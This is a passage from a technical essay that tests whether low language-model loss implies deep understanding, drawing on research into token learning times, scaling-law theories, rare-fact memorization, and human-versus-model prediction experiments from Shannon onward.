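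In the grandfather example, ε would have to fall below about 0.0005 bits per token, nearly 500 times less than Chinchilla's excess. By the standard scaling law, making both the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess. It would take about nine such steps, or a billionfold increase in both, before we could infer from the average loss alone that the model must distinguish living grandfathers from dead ones. Real models may learn to do so much earlier, but we couldn't tell from the average.

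Chinchilla's excess loss has room for nearly 500 complete blind spots of this size. A smaller excess has room for fewer, so a model with very low loss must have learned a great deal about what affects the text. But low loss doesn't guarantee that the model has learned any particular rare thing, unless the excess is too small to fit even one such blind spot.

The third premise makes the problem worse, because it implies that the late errors are mostly about causes, minds, rules and states. If so, the excess is concentrated where it must be low for the argument to work, and the average understates it there. Saunshi and colleagues point out that the limit describes the worst case, and that a model whose errors don't depend on the context would do about as well on a rare kind of text as on the rest, but under the third premise the errors do depend on the context.

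Arora and Goyal have a partial answer. In their theory, each passage requires several skills drawn at random from a large set. The passage about the permit requires pronoun resolution, an understanding of "because" and some knowledge of city councils. Because of this mixing, errors on a small fraction of passages can't make most skills unreliable. For example, the theory might guarantee that at least 80% of skills fail in no more than 16% of the passages that need them.

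That leaves up to 20% of skills with no guarantee. The theory weights each skill by its frequency, so when some skills are more common than others, the 20% could include an enormous number of rare ones. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that many skills "may not get learnt".

A predictor can even have a low average excess when it ignores everything but the recent past. In *Prediction with a Short Memory*, Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) study predictors that use only the last ℓ observations. They prove that the best such predictor has an average excess of at most I/ℓ, where I is the number of bits of information that the whole past gives about the whole future. A surprising word carries information about the earlier past, and it stays in the window for the next ℓ predictions. If I is 10 bits, a window of 100 observations keeps the average excess to at most 0.1 bits, even if some dependencies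 stretch back a million positions.

This method wouldn't work for real text. For language, I is probably very large, since longer contexts keep lowering the loss, and nobody could store a table of every possible 100-word window. Still, the theorem shows that a small average excess doesn't require a long memory. Sharan and colleagues conclude that average error is a bad metric where long-range dependencies matter. They suggest scoring predictors only at selected positions, or giving more credit for predicting less common words.

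### Learning a faint signal amid noise

Gwern worried that the signal for abilities like logical reasoning might be too faint to learn from any realistic amount of text. In the grandfather example, the amount of evidence isn't the problem. A statistician who already suspected that the choice between "is" and "was" depends on whether the grandfather is alive would gain about 0.53 bits of evidence from each case, so twenty cases would give odds of more than a thousand to one.

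Training also averages over a lot of text before each change to the model. The largest batches in *DeepSeek-V4* contain 94.4 million tokens, enough for about 85,000 grandfather cases at the assumed rate. Those cases push the parameters in a consistent direction, while unrelated pushes from the rest of the batch go in many directions and should partly cancel out.

Unlike the statistician, who already suspects which feature of the preceding text matters, the training program has to discover it. This can be extremely hard even with plenty of evidence, as Sharan and colleagues show with a problem called noisy parity. Each example is a string of zeros and ones, followed by an answer that indicates whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd. Some of the answers are wrong. Knowing all but one of the secret positions doesn't help predict the answer, so a learner can't improve gradually,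 and the work required by the best known methods grows almost exponentially with the length of the string. The researchers construct sequences that are at least this hard to predict well.

Stories are easier to learn than parity because a model can start with one clue and add others. "Funeral", "widow" and "in his memory" each make "was" more likely on their own. But in learning this way, the model also picks up shortcuts that remove most of the loss.

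A small network can learn a similar distinction from a weak signal. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained one on short sequences that pair two subjects with attributes, such as the capital of France with Paris and Churchill's nationality with British. In most sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. After a false first pair, the model should therefore give the correct second attribute a lower probability. If a fraction ρ of the sequences is true and there are very many possible attributes, ignoring whether the first pair was true adds H(ρ) to the loss, where H(ρ) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities ρ and 1 − ρ. That is 1 bit if half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

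Even at 99%, the network learned to separate true sequences from false ones, though more slowly than it memorized the individual facts. Real text contains a similar signal because false claims tend to cluster. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two event mentions from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as expected by chance. But their network had nothing else to learn, and "true" in the experiment meant only the most frequent attribute.

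A language model has limited capacity and much else to learn. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters memorized almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Above a share of about 30%, it began to memorize them. According to Gu and colleagues, a model with limited capacity behaves as if it were packing a knapsack, storing whatever lowers the loss most for the space it takes up. Below a certain share, a biography doesn't lower the loss enough to be stored, and more training barely helps.

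Biographies are a hard case because each birthplace is a separate fact that helps in only a few passages. A rule about the living and the dead applies to everyone, so a model should gain more from storing it. Yet Gu and colleagues found the same sudden threshold when the task was calculating the slope of a line through two points, which does follow a rule. The threshold was lower for larger models, so a large model may learn a rare regularity that a small one misses, even when both are trained on the same text with the same objective.

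Tests on rare words also show differences that an average would largely hide. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compares how well language models handle words of different frequencies. In one of its tests, the gap between the best and worst models was 3.8 times as large for the rarest words as for the most common ones. Accuracy was much lower on rare words but clearly above chance, even for words that appeared only once in training. The models may have guessed the meaning of such a word from its parts or learned it from that one exposure.

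## Which words are learned last

The third premise is that models learn frequent and shallow regularities first, so the excess loss late in training comes largely from words that depend on causes, minds, rules and states. This goes beyond the fact that a model's loss stays high for longer on rare words than on common ones. Researchers can check the order of learning fairly easily by saving copies of a model during training and measuring each copy's loss on the same text. It is harder to find out why a model learns a word late, because the word may take reasoning to predict or may just be rare, like the name of an obscure village.

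### Learning times of single tokens

The most detailed measurements come from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They did more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. For the main analysis, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English, including books, papers, mathematics, explicit reasoning and code. At many points during training, they recorded the loss on every token of a fixed validation set. They measured each occurrence of a token separately, since a word like "was" can be easy to predict in one context and hard in another.

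The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on a single token usually didn't. It stayed high for a while, dropped over a fairly short stretch of training and then stayed low. Wang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to each token's loss:

loss at step a ≈ ℓ + Δ[1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The loss is about ℓ + Δ long before step τ, when σ is close to 0, and about ℓ long after it, when σ is close to 1. So Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its steepness, and τ, the midpoint, is the token's learning time.

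The drops looked much alike whenever they happened. In each of seven kinds of text, the median drop was within 5% of the overall median. The timing of the drops varied, with the model learning many tokens early and progressively fewer later, in a long tail that roughly followed a power law. The rate at which the average loss fell therefore depended mainly on how many tokens the model was learning at the time. The researchers could closely reconstruct this rate from just the learning times and one average shape for the drop. The same method worked when they varied the amount of data (50 runs) or the size of the model (60 runs) instead of following one model through training.

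The model learned common tokens early and rare tokens late. For each token, the researchers also found the shortest stretch of preceding text that gave 90% of the predictive performance of the full context. The longer this stretch was, the later the model learned the token, and the trend continued past 256 tokens. On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then those from mathematics and text rich in factual knowledge, and finally those from explicit reasoning, question answering and, last of all, code.

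Late tokens are therefore rarer, need more context and come more often from text that people find demanding. This is roughly what the third premise predicts, but the three properties overlap. Code, for instance, is full of unusual names that the programmer defined many lines earlier. The study averages over each property separately, so we can't tell whether tokens that need a long context are still learned late when they are as common as the others. We also can't tell whether code is learned late because it is hard or because of how much of it the training text contained. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* says models learn mathematics late from a raw web crawl because of how much of it the crawl contains.

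### Frequency and depth

Two experiments with artificial tasks separate the effects of frequency and difficulty. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on 500 equally difficult tasks. Each task was an easier, noise-free version of the parity problem that Sharan and colleagues used, with three secret positions in a string of 100 digits. The tasks differed only in which positions counted and how often each task came up. The networks learned each task quite suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly.

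By contrast, Wang and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common, and scored it only on the answer. It learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last. So a model can take longer to learn calculations with more steps even when they are just as common. Either frequency or depth could therefore produce the order in which models learn words in real text, and the third premise holds only if depth accounts for much of that order.

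The older experiment was a test of a theory that has shaped much of the later work. Michaud and colleagues proposed that what a model learns comes in discrete pieces, which they called quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. Suppose the kth most useful quantum helps with a fraction of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), and that each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens it helps with. If a model has learned the n most useful ones, its excess loss comes from all the rest:

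excess ∝ Σ k^−(α+1) over all k > n, which is approximately proportional to n^−α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, and the excess falls as N^−α, the form of a standard scaling law. If instead a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, it can learn about D^(1/(α+1)) quanta from D examples, and the excess falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

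This theory ranks quanta only by how often they help, so a deep rule with many uses comes before a trivial fact with few. A rule for keeping track of who has died would help in every memoir and family history, while a particular villager's date of birth might help on two web pages. If models learned in order of use, the last things they learned would be the narrowest, so the theory does not support the slogan that the last bits are deepest.

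The evidence that real language models work this way is limited. Michaud and colleagues examined about 10 million tokens of text with models from the Pythia series. The loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes, as if several quanta contributed. They also sorted 10,000 tokens into clusters by which parameters each token's loss depended on. In one cluster, the tokens continued numerical sequences. The theory predicts that cluster sizes should fall with rank at a slope of about −1.08, and they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But the prediction uses an exponent for the whole loss, with no floor subtracted. DeepMind's exponent of 0.34 for the excess loss would give −1.34, which fits just as well.

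Later work has revised the account of how models acquire quanta. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, derived the power law of subtasks from a model of the data, but concluded that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, not one by one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that the original theory usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with training steps, and proposes alternatives, including a "Domino model" in which networks learn skills one after another. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the basic idea, applying it to models that read the same text repeatedly, and assumes that more passes over a corpus can't supply rare skills that the corpus lacks.

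The most relevant revision is that skills can depend on each other. Michaud and colleagues treated quanta as independent, though they suspected that a hierarchy would be more realistic. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can predict a token only once it has learned the slowest of the regularities that the token depends on. A word that depends on several regularities at once would then be learned late, even if each of them is common. The murderer's name on the last page of a detective novel is such a word, since it depends on motives, opportunities and what each character knew.

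Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested this kind of dependence with 91 short tasks. Some were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and others chained simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested models from four families at intervals during training and counted a task as learned when a model first reached a fixed accuracy on it. In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned the combined task no earlier than its components. In 19 it learned the combined task before one component, and in 3 before both.

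The order was also similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, followed by simple operations on words, extracting a stated fact from a passage, and simple cases of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Logical operations and simple world knowledge came next, and multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning came last. But the correlations were much lower when Liu and colleagues instead defined learning as reaching a given fraction of a model's own best accuracy.

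A model may also be unable to benefit from difficult text until it has learned easier material. In the arithmetic experiment, Wang and colleagues continued training partly trained models on a mixture in which 5% of the examples had random wrong answers. Corrupting examples that the original model had never learned made almost no difference. Adding more of the examples that the model was about to learn let it reach a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times faster. This supports part of Gwern's worry about faint signals, since a hard example can be no more useful than noise to a model that hasn't learned enough yet, though it may become useful later.

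### The detective novel and the average book

Tokens from books are learned early, which is awkward for the claim that the words requiring the most understanding to predict are learned last. We would expect to find many more such words in novels, with their scheming dinner guests and detectives about to name the culprit, than in code or question answering.

Such words barely affect the average because there are so few of them. An 80,000-word novel has about 112,000 tokens, at 1.4 tokens per word. Suppose the model learns the murderer's name at the end of training and the other tokens 30% of the way through, on average. The name then raises the novel's average learning time by less than a hundred-thousandth of the training run. Even if one token in a hundred depended on the plot like this, the average would rise by only 0.7% of the run. Most of a novel is ordinary prose, so an early average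 shows only that ordinary prose is easy for models to learn.

The method of dating tokens is a second reason for caution. Suppose the model first gives the culprit's name a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 10 bits. It then learns that names from earlier in a story tend to recur and divides its probability equally among eight suspects, which lowers the loss to 3 bits. Much later, it learns to use the clues and narrows the list to two, which lowers the loss to 1 bit. A single sigmoid fitted to this curve would probably mostly reflect the 7-bit drop, so the name would be dated as learned early. The later 2-bit drop, which came from following the plot, would hardly affect the date.

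Tokens with several drops are probably common, because Michaud and colleagues found that most tokens improve at several model sizes. The sigmoids reproduce the average loss closely, so whatever they miss must be small in total. But errors about plots and people may contribute less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, far too little to show up in that comparison.

A model may also never learn the murderer's name. Wang and colleagues found some tokens whose loss did not fall during the run, so those tokens have no learning time. To name the murderer, the model needs much of the novel in its context, but the longest category in the study's analysis of context included everything over 256 tokens, and 256 tokens is less than a page.

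### Learning to use distant text

Scheibner and colleagues, who found that loss on web text was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to see how a model learns to use distant text. Its loss with little context quickly came close to its final value, while its loss with long contexts fell much more slowly and was still falling later in training. The difference was small but clear, and it agrees with the learning times of single tokens.

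Cagnetta and colleagues offer an explanation for why distant text comes late. To use a word that lies n tokens back, a model must first detect that it has something to do with the next one. In the text they studied, the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, roughly as n^−β. A sample of P tokens also contains chance correlations of about P^(−1/2), which hide any real ones that are weaker. The two are equal at the distance

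n* = P^(1/(2β))

Beyond this distance, the model can't yet tell a real dependence from a chance correlation. In the paper's measurements, the entropy of the next token also approaches its limit roughly as n^−γ as the context grows. Substituting n* for n gives a loss that approaches its limit as P^(−γ/(2β)). Both exponents come from measurements of language, with nothing fitted to the scaling law. The predicted slope closely matched the measured one for small models trained on Wikipedia articles and on a collection of simple machine-written stories.

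The theory assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of everything within the distance n*. If so, the loss that remains late in training comes mainly from text that is still too far away for the model to use. This fits the freezer and detective examples, where the crucial information comes long before the word. But the theory's correlations are between pairs of tokens, and very simple things produce those. For example, an article about whales is likely to mention whales in both its first and last paragraphs.

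*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* studies grammars whose rules have random weights, so the strings they generate aren't about anything. With a few additional assumptions, the theory reproduces the way a language model's loss declines with context. Long-range structure in text may reflect a plot, but grammar-like structure with no subject matter can produce a similar decline.

Topic alone is probably not enough to explain the measurements. Scheibner and colleagues consider the possibility that distant text only helps a model identify the kind of document, after which words are drawn as if from a bag of words about whales or tax law. If so, the loss should level off once the model has identified the bag. Since the loss doesn't level off on web text, the entropy of words from a known bag would have to be less than half a bit per character, which is very little for words that have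 only a subject in common.

They also noticed that with more context, a growing share of tokens become almost perfectly predictable. These tokens account for about half of the decline in the model's average uncertainty, and a gradual shift in the other tokens accounts for the rest. The near-certain tokens could include both a culprit's name and the tenth repetition of a company's slogan.

### Why the hardest words are often noise

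One could also look at where a trained model's loss is highest. Michaud and colleagues report that in the Pythia models, losses near zero were by far the most common but added little to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits. These tokens don't necessarily show what the model has yet to understand, because a high loss may be part of the floor, the loss that no model can remove.

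*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on where models can still improve. Developers set a model's parameters to random values before training, and this study compared models that started from values of the usual size with models that started from much smaller ones. With suitable changes to the design, smaller starting values gave a lower loss. The researchers then compared the two kinds of model on 4 billion tokens of validation text to see which predictions had improved.

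On most tokens, the probability of the right answer changed little or fell slightly, but on a minority it rose a lot. Hang and colleagues ranked tokens by difficulty, measured as the two models' average loss, and split them into ten equal groups. The gains were largest on moderately to highly difficult tokens, not on the hardest, which they say were typically noisy fragments or rare symbols that neither model could predict. In their example, a short derivation about a quadratic function, the model with smaller starting values did better on the derivative, the slope, the condition that the gradient is zero, and the resulting critical point, all of which follow from the text before them.

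The gains on easy tokens are small partly because of how they are measured. The measure is the difference between two probabilities relative to their sum, so it must be close to zero when both models are nearly certain. That doesn't explain the weaker gains on the hardest tokens, where a tiny probability could easily double. The result therefore suggests that much of the loss a better model can remove comes from tokens that are not the hardest. But the derivation is a single, selected example, and the smaller starting values also raised trivia scores by 4.2 percentage points, almost as much as they raised scores on grade-school mathematics. The study also compares two training methods rather than early and late stages of one run.

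### Are the last bits mostly rare facts?

A simpler explanation is that some words come late because each depends on a fact that helps with only a few tokens. After learning grammar and common associations, a model still has an enormous number of names, dates, places and titles to memorize. Memorizing them could take the rest of its training, and its loss would fall slowly and smoothly for as long as developers kept adding parameters and text.

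Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, turn this into a theory. They describe text as the product of a fixed syntax and a growing stock of facts, some far more common than others. For a learner with N units of training data, they show that the excess loss is at most about

C₁/N + C₂/N^(1−α)

if we ignore logarithmic factors. The first term comes from syntax and the second from facts, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the frequencies of facts are distributed. If α is 0.5, a hundred times more data makes the syntax term a hundred times smaller but the fact term only ten times smaller. Late in training, nearly all of the bound therefore comes from facts, and the rarest facts come last.

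Their experiments with artificial biographies are consistent with this account. Small models lowered their loss only on the most common facts, and larger models went on to rarer ones. Even with ample training, a model failed to learn facts that were too rare for its size. But the theory has no component for reasoning, causes or beliefs, so rare facts are the only possible source of late reductions in loss. It shows that rare facts are enough to produce the familiar scaling curves, but not that they produce them in real text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) uses even fewer ingredients, connecting neural scaling to the statistics of word frequency and vocabulary growth. We therefore can't infer what a model is learning from the smoothness of its scaling law.

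Measurements on real text also suggest that rare words are learned last. Oh, Yue and Schuler found in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation...* (2024) that models of all sizes learn to predict frequent tokens well, with little difference between them early in training. Larger models do better later, on rare tokens. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared a model trained on 125 billion tokens with one trained on a trillion. The longer training improved scores on two tests of grade-school mathematics only marginally, compared with the gains on tests that rely more on stored knowledge. Test scores don't directly measure loss on ordinary text, but if the later training had mostly taught the model to reason, we'd expect the mathematics scores to have improved more than the others.

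But predicting a rare word doesn't always require knowing a rare fact. A reader can anticipate the rare word "arsenic", for example, if the cook bought rat poison in chapter two. Oh, Yue and Schuler attribute part of the larger models' advantage on rare words to their effective use of a longer context. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) found that a model's loss on a word follows the word's overall frequency most closely in the smallest model tested, after only 128 training steps. The connection weakens with more training or a larger model, as we'd expect if context increasingly determines the predictions.

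Memorized facts alone also don't easily explain when models learn the tokens that need a long context. To complete "The capital of Burkina Faso is", a model needs only that sentence, however rarely the fact comes up. If late loss came only from facts like this, there would be little reason for late tokens to need several hundred tokens of context. But the context may be needed only to identify which village or which Smith the text is about.

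Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, found a late improvement that doesn't look like memorization of facts. They studied models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The tokens that had stopped improving after a tenth of training were mainly prepositions, determiners and punctuation, which supports the usual account of what is learned first. To study later learning, they generated text that a small model found likely and a large one did not. It was grammatical but often made little sense, as in "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". During training, the probability that the larger models gave such text rose and then fell, while the smallest model's never fell. To detect the problem in that example, a model has to connect "fortunately" with how good news normally ends, and memorized facts would not help.

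Rare facts and names probably account for most of the tokens learned late in ordinary web text. They are extremely numerous, and both the theory and the frequency measurements support this conclusion. But there is good evidence that late learning also includes better use of context and, at least in some cases, inference. The third premise is that the late excess comes *largely* from causes, minds, rules and states, and none of these measurements establishes that.

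The rival account doesn't show that models lack understanding, either. A model may learn a general rule that helps in millions of places long before it learns the last facts. It could already keep track of who is alive and who is dead while most of its remaining excess loss came from facts about villages and birthdays. Gwern would then be wrong that the last bits are deepest, but might still be right that a model with very low loss has had to learn deep things along the way.

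### Sorting late words by the knowledge they need

None of these studies sorts the words that models learn late in ordinary text by the kind of knowledge needed to predict them. Wang and colleagues sort tokens by source, frequency and context length. Liu and colleagues come closest, but they sort test questions, and the facts in their tasks are common ones such as capitals and currencies. Their results therefore don't show whether models learn multistep reasoning before or after obscure facts, such as a little-known person's birthplace. Michaud and colleagues do cluster tokens by skill, but only tokens that the smallest Pythia model already predicted almost perfectly.

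Wang and colleagues have published the loss curves of a million tokens, which provide much of the raw material for such a study. People could read the text before each token learned late and judge what would allow a reader to predict it. The categories might include a memorized fact, a word copied from earlier in the text, a calculation, the location of an object, a cause, and a character's belief. The study would also need a category for the writer's free choices, which researchers could identify by asking people to bet on the next word before seeing it.

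The comparison group should consist of earlier tokens with the same frequency, from the same kind of text. Otherwise, the results would again fail to separate rarity from depth. The researchers should also count bits as well as tokens, since the third premise is about shares of the excess loss. To catch cases like the detective's, they would need to look for smaller drops after the main one. They would also need many tokens. If a case like the grandfather's comes up once in 1,100 tokens, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one, while a million tokens of ordinary prose would contain about 900.

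Human labels are imperfect because people may disagree about what a word requires. Hang and colleagues classify HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, as commonsense reasoning, while *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* groups it with tests of memory. Experiments on the model could supplement the labels. If placing a relevant encyclopedia entry before the passage containing a late word removes most of the excess loss on that word, the model was missing a fact.

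If the entry doesn't help, researchers could let the model reason in writing before it predicts the token. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes a method that does this for each next token. Researchers could use it to record which late tokens become easier to predict after reasoning. Written reasoning can also help a model recall a fact, so they would want to change the story as well. If they move the rat poison from the cook's cupboard to the gardener's shed, a model that follows the plot should shift probability from the cook's name to the gardener's.

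## Comparing models with humans by their loss

The easiest way to judge a model's progress, until someone sorts its remaining errors by the knowledge they require, is to compare its total loss with a person's. *The Scaling Hypothesis* does this, using human performance of about 0.7 bits per character as the target. A fair comparison requires measuring human loss the same way as a model's, which is hard because nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 possible next tokens.

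### Guessing and betting on letters

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, using only the 26 letters and the space. The subject kept guessing each character until he or she got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 characters, the subject got 79 on the first guess and 8 on the second, and needed more than five guesses for only 8.

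The guess numbers contain the same information as the passage. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could turn the numbers back into letters. Shannon could therefore estimate the entropy of English from how often each guess number came up. If q₁ is the fraction of letters that took one guess, q₂ the fraction that took two, and so on, then

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy per letter ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

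The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that takes the subject's ranking of the letters and always gives the first choice a probability of q₁, the second q₂, and so on. When the subject knew the preceding 100 or so letters, q₁ was 0.80 and q₂ was 0.07. A letter guessed on the first try has a penalty of 0.32 bits, and a letter guessed on the second has a penalty of 3.8 bits. The average penalty was 1.3 bits, and the entropy can't be higher than that.

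The left-hand side is the smallest entropy that could produce the same guess numbers. A text has this entropy if, at every position, all the letters still possible are equally likely. With these figures, a single letter would be certain 73% of the time, and the lower bound is 0.6 bits. Shannon proved the bound only for an ideal guesser, who always tries letters in order of their true probability, but rough calculations made him fairly confident that it held for his data.

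Neither number is quite a human loss. The 1.3 bits combine a person's ranking with probabilities a statistician calculated afterwards, and nobody scored 0.6. There was also little data. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) repeated the game with online workers in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*. They collected 172,954 guesses and estimated the entropy at 1.22 bits per character. They warn that too few guesses can make the estimate too low.

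Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, replaced guesses with bets. Before each letter, the subject divides all their money among the 27 symbols. The money on the right symbol comes back multiplied by 27, and the rest is gone. Someone who has $1 and puts half of it on "e" has $13.50 if "e" comes next. If the subject starts with $1 and b₁, b₂ and so on are the shares placed on the letters that came, the capital after n letters is

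Sₙ = 27ⁿ × b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ

and taking logarithms gives

log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ = −(1/n) Σ log₂ bᵢ

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor whose probabilities are the bettor's shares, so the winnings give a true human loss. According to Debowski (2018), a committee of bettors had a loss of 1.25 bits per character on the biography of Thomas Jefferson that Shannon had used. Gwern's figure of 0.7 is far below that and close to the lower bound, which no one achieved.

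With 100 characters of context, the language models that Scheibner and colleagues tested on web text were already within Shannon's bounds. But Shannon used a biography of Jefferson, and the models also had to predict capitals and punctuation. To find out whether people or models predict better, we need to test both on the same text.

### People against small models

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues reported two such experiments in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) and revised their analysis in 2024. In the first, 60 people worked through random web pages, guessing the single most likely next token and then seeing the right one. They were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with 125 million parameters, did better than every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much, since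 the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

Many tokens are fragments of words, which people aren't used to predicting. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap between humans and models shrank considerably, but they couldn't say why. The players may have struggled with fragments, but the filter also removes many rare names, which models know better than people do.

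A person's best guess doesn't show what probabilities they would give the other tokens, so the second experiment tried to estimate human perplexity. Each of 54 participants read a passage of up to 120 tokens and saw two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). The participant then rated how likely a given candidate was to be the real one, choosing from eleven probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%.

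Answers like these give ratios, and enough ratios determine a probability. Suppose only three words could come next, and a reader thinks the real one is twice as likely as the second and four times as likely as the third. Relative to the real word, the three probabilities are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which sum to 1.75, so the reader's probability for the real word is 1/1.75, or 0.57. In general, if h(x) is the reader's probability for x and y is the real token,

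h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x)/h(y)]

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Asking for 50,000 ratios per passage is out of the question. Most of the sum comes from the likelier tokens, though, so the researchers sampled candidates from GPT-2 small and gave less weight to those it generates often, to correct for their turning up more. They also had to assume that all the participants shared one set of probabilities, and they designed the scoring so that players had no reason to guess which candidate a machine had written.

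The estimated human perplexity was higher than that of GPT-2 small, and the differences between people and models were much larger than half a bit per token. The exact size of these differences is uncertain. There were only 120 passages, with about ten sampled candidates each, and so few samples tend to make the estimated human loss too low. Other errors make people look worse than they are, because the interface allowed only eleven answers, some players found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at stating probabilities.

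That last problem can raise the loss considerably. Suppose a reader picks the right one of two words 90% of the time but always claims to be 99% sure. The reader's loss is 0.68 bits per choice, while someone who was right equally often but claimed to be 90% sure would have a loss of 0.47 bits. The extra 0.21 bits come from overconfidence, not from following the story less well.

Still, only a very large correction would put people ahead of GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues think that some people might beat GPT-2 small with enough practice, but that even the best would probably lose to much larger models.

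### What models know that readers don't

Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the models' lead to memory. A typical English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model is likely to give "Tupelo" a high probability, but many readers never knew his birthplace or have forgotten it. Models also keep an exact record of the text in front of them. If a passage repeats, a model can give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, while people predict them much less accurately.

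Reading times show that language models' predictions have diverged from people's. People read predictable words faster, so a model that predicts as they do should account for how long they spend on each word. Up to about 2022, models with lower loss fit reading times better. Oh and Linzen report that further reductions in loss since then have made the fit worse, and that models predict proper names in particular much better than readers do.

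Some of the models' advantage looks more like comprehension. Readers struggle to work out that the rat did the eating in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", and models seem to have much less trouble. But a model can greatly lower its average loss just by predicting names and repeated passages better, without understanding causes or motives any better.

### A mistaken comparison with GPT-3

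In 2020, Gwern thought that people predicted text much better than GPT-3. In a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern estimated that GPT-3 had "somewhere around twice the absolute error of a human". Halving GPT-3's loss of 1.73 gave a human loss of about 0.86, and Gwern calculated that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing power to match it. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible, but it has a more basic problem than how far it extends.

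GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token equals 2.5 bits per token, or about 0.5 to 0.6 bits per character. This was already below the essay's human benchmark of 0.7 bits per character. Comparing 1.73 directly with 0.7, without converting the units, would wrongly suggest that GPT-3 was far behind humans.

The footnote's human loss of 0.86 is also implausibly low. If it is in nats per token, it equals 0.25 to 0.31 bits per character, about half of Shannon's lower bound. It is also below the 0.38 to 0.48 bits per character that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated as the lowest possible loss on recent web text. The texts differ, but people can't predict better than an ideal predictor with the same context.

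The factor of two had a weak basis. Gwern took it from perplexities on a few benchmarks, and the main human figure, a perplexity of 12, was an extrapolation. As Shlegeris and colleagues explain, people had rated sentences by how human they seemed, and researchers had then extended a curve fitted to weak models far beyond the data, without measuring anyone's predictions. Perplexities also exaggerate differences in loss, because halving the perplexity lowers the loss by 1 bit per word rather than halving it. GPT-3's perplexity on a different benchmark was 20.5, or 4.4 bits per word, against 3.6 bits for a perplexity of 12.

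GPT-3 passed the human level in 2020 if that level is 0.7, and passed it easily if it is the bettors' 1.25. Yet the same essay treats GPT-3 as a model with much left to learn. The mismatch is greater for GPT-2, which seems to predict web text better than people do but writes far less coherently. A person can write well by finding one good continuation, without being able to give a probability for every continuation that someone might have written, as prediction requires. A total loss at or below the human level is therefore poor evidence of human-level understanding.

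### Loss on the words that matter

A defender of the argument can reply that a low total loss was never enough to show understanding. Gwern's 2020 essay sets two conditions for a model that understands. Its loss must be below 0.7, and it must predict *every* string as well as a person could. GPT-3 met only the first. A person may predict names and boilerplate worse than a model does, but still do better on the few words that depend on knowing how a freezer works or what someone's motive is.

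A model can have a lower average loss than a person and still fail to tell whether the grandfather is alive. Suppose the model's loss is half a bit per token lower on average. The grandfather case was assumed to arise about once every 1,100 tokens, and over that many tokens the model's total loss is 550 bits lower. Failing to tell whether he is alive reduces that advantage by only 0.53 bits.

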